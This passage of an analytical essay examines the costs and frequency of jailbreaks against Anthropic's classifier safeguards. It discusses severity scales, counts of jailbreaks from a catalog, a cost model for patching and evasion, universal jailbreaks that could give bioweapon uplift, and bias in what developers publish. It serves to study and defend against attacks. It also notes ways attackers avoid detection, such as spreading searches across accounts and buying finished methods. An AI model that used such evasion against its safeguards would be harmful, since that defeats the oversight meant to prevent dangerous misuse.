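A dispute like this also affects how many jailbreaks are counted. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An attack that only unblocks requests within this margin counts as a success if the measure is getting past a block, but as a failure if the measure is gaining something dangerous. Widening the margin can therefore lead to more reported jailbreaks even if the model becomes safer.

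To separate these cases, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero overall. A method for making a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in 2021, would have rated as severe before anyone knew about the flaw and would rate zero now, although the model's behavior is the same. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the report's finding should also rate at or near zero. The scale is sensible, but outsiders should do the scoring, because a company that rates attacks on its own product has a reason to rate them as minor.

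0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, ran its catalog against three Anthropic models. According to its *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is too low. The trend is encouraging, but it comes from known attacks, which in the arena replays made Claude Opus 4.5 look far more robust than it was.

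*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded in the same month that both models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure." At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true, because a model can fail often on separate requests even if no single method works on all of them.

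### How quickly a repair has to come

A defender can make an attack less worthwhile by making it harder to find or by blocking it sooner. If a new jailbreak takes C hours to develop and works for W days before the developer blocks it, an attacker who wants constant access must spend an average of C/W hours a day on replacements. If each jailbreak takes seven hours to develop, as it did for AISI, the attacker needs only 14 minutes a day against a developer who takes 30 days to respond. Cutting the response time to one day raises this to seven hours a day, the same increase as making each jailbreak take 30 times longer to develop.

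The calculation assumes that each repair blocks the old method completely and that the next method takes just as long to find, but both assumptions can fail. C falls after the first success if a narrow patch lets the attacker return with a small variation, and rises if the patch closes a whole class of attacks.

The developer also can't start responding until it learns of the attack. Anthropic plans to watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers suggests that this could work. The attack was hard to stop within a single conversation, but it set off many flags while searching for a method. The session limit in the Gandalf study relied on the same pattern. However, an attacker may spread the search over many accounts, or buy a finished method and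 set off few flags.

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic said it would start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and would create a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has not published response times that would show how well this works. Developers can't protect a model this way once users have downloaded it. They can't patch users' copies, so W has no limit, and users can switch off any separate filter.

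### Who attacks in practice

Most evidence about attack costs comes from experts paid to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were not novel and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. An ordinary company therefore has good reason to install updates and protect passwords before worrying about the attacks in research papers.

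It is weaker evidence about what an AI developer should prepare for. The agency was describing people who use AI to attack organizations, and they may never need to break a well-guarded model if a weaker one is enough. The agency can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed, which probably leaves out some of the most skilled. And attackers use old methods partly because those still work. If every company followed good practice, attackers might turn to new methods more often, much as Lucas argued that people change their behavior when economic policy changes.

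The strongest attacker matters more when a single success does more damage. If a filter against fraudulent emails stops 99% of attempts, the remaining 1% costs money but is usually bearable. With biological weapons, a single success could outweigh everything the filter stopped. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which could help an untrained person through a long technical process. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps, the chance of getting all the details would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

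That figure assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak makes them dependent, because a method that works at one step works at nearly all of them. The model fairly describes an amateur with a collection of unreliable tricks, but not someone who has bought a universal jailbreak from an expert. Developers of safeguards against such weapons have to plan for the buyer, even if nearly everyone they see has only unreliable tricks.

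### What companies choose to publish

Most figures on deployed safeguards come from the companies that sell them. In May 2025, Anthropic ran another bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, on classifiers it had not yet released. Anthropic later updated *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) to note that the program had ended, but did not add the results. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues probably includes them, because it covers the same chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original design. If so, participants found four universal jailbreaks, but readers had to wait about eight months to learn this.

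The company's summary of that paper says that a bounty on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak. This presumably refers to the public challenge, but the summary omits the four in the paper and the footnote about outside experts who broke the two-stage system. Anthropic did publish all of these facts somewhere, which is more than most developers do, and it would be unfortunate if openness made its products look worse than those of companies that disclose nothing.

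Selection also affects which defenses have a record. A company that tries five filters and drops the four that attackers break easily will usually write about only the fifth. Even if all five were equally strong and the fifth had a lucky test, its published score would look good, and it would probably do worse on the next test. Readers could correct for this if companies announced every test in advance and reported every result, including those for abandoned designs.

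Outside testers have their own incentives. 0DIN and Penligent sell security services, so alarming results help their business. AISI sells no product, but it often withholds the names of the systems it breaks, so one company's progress is hard to follow. It also depends on developers for access. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.
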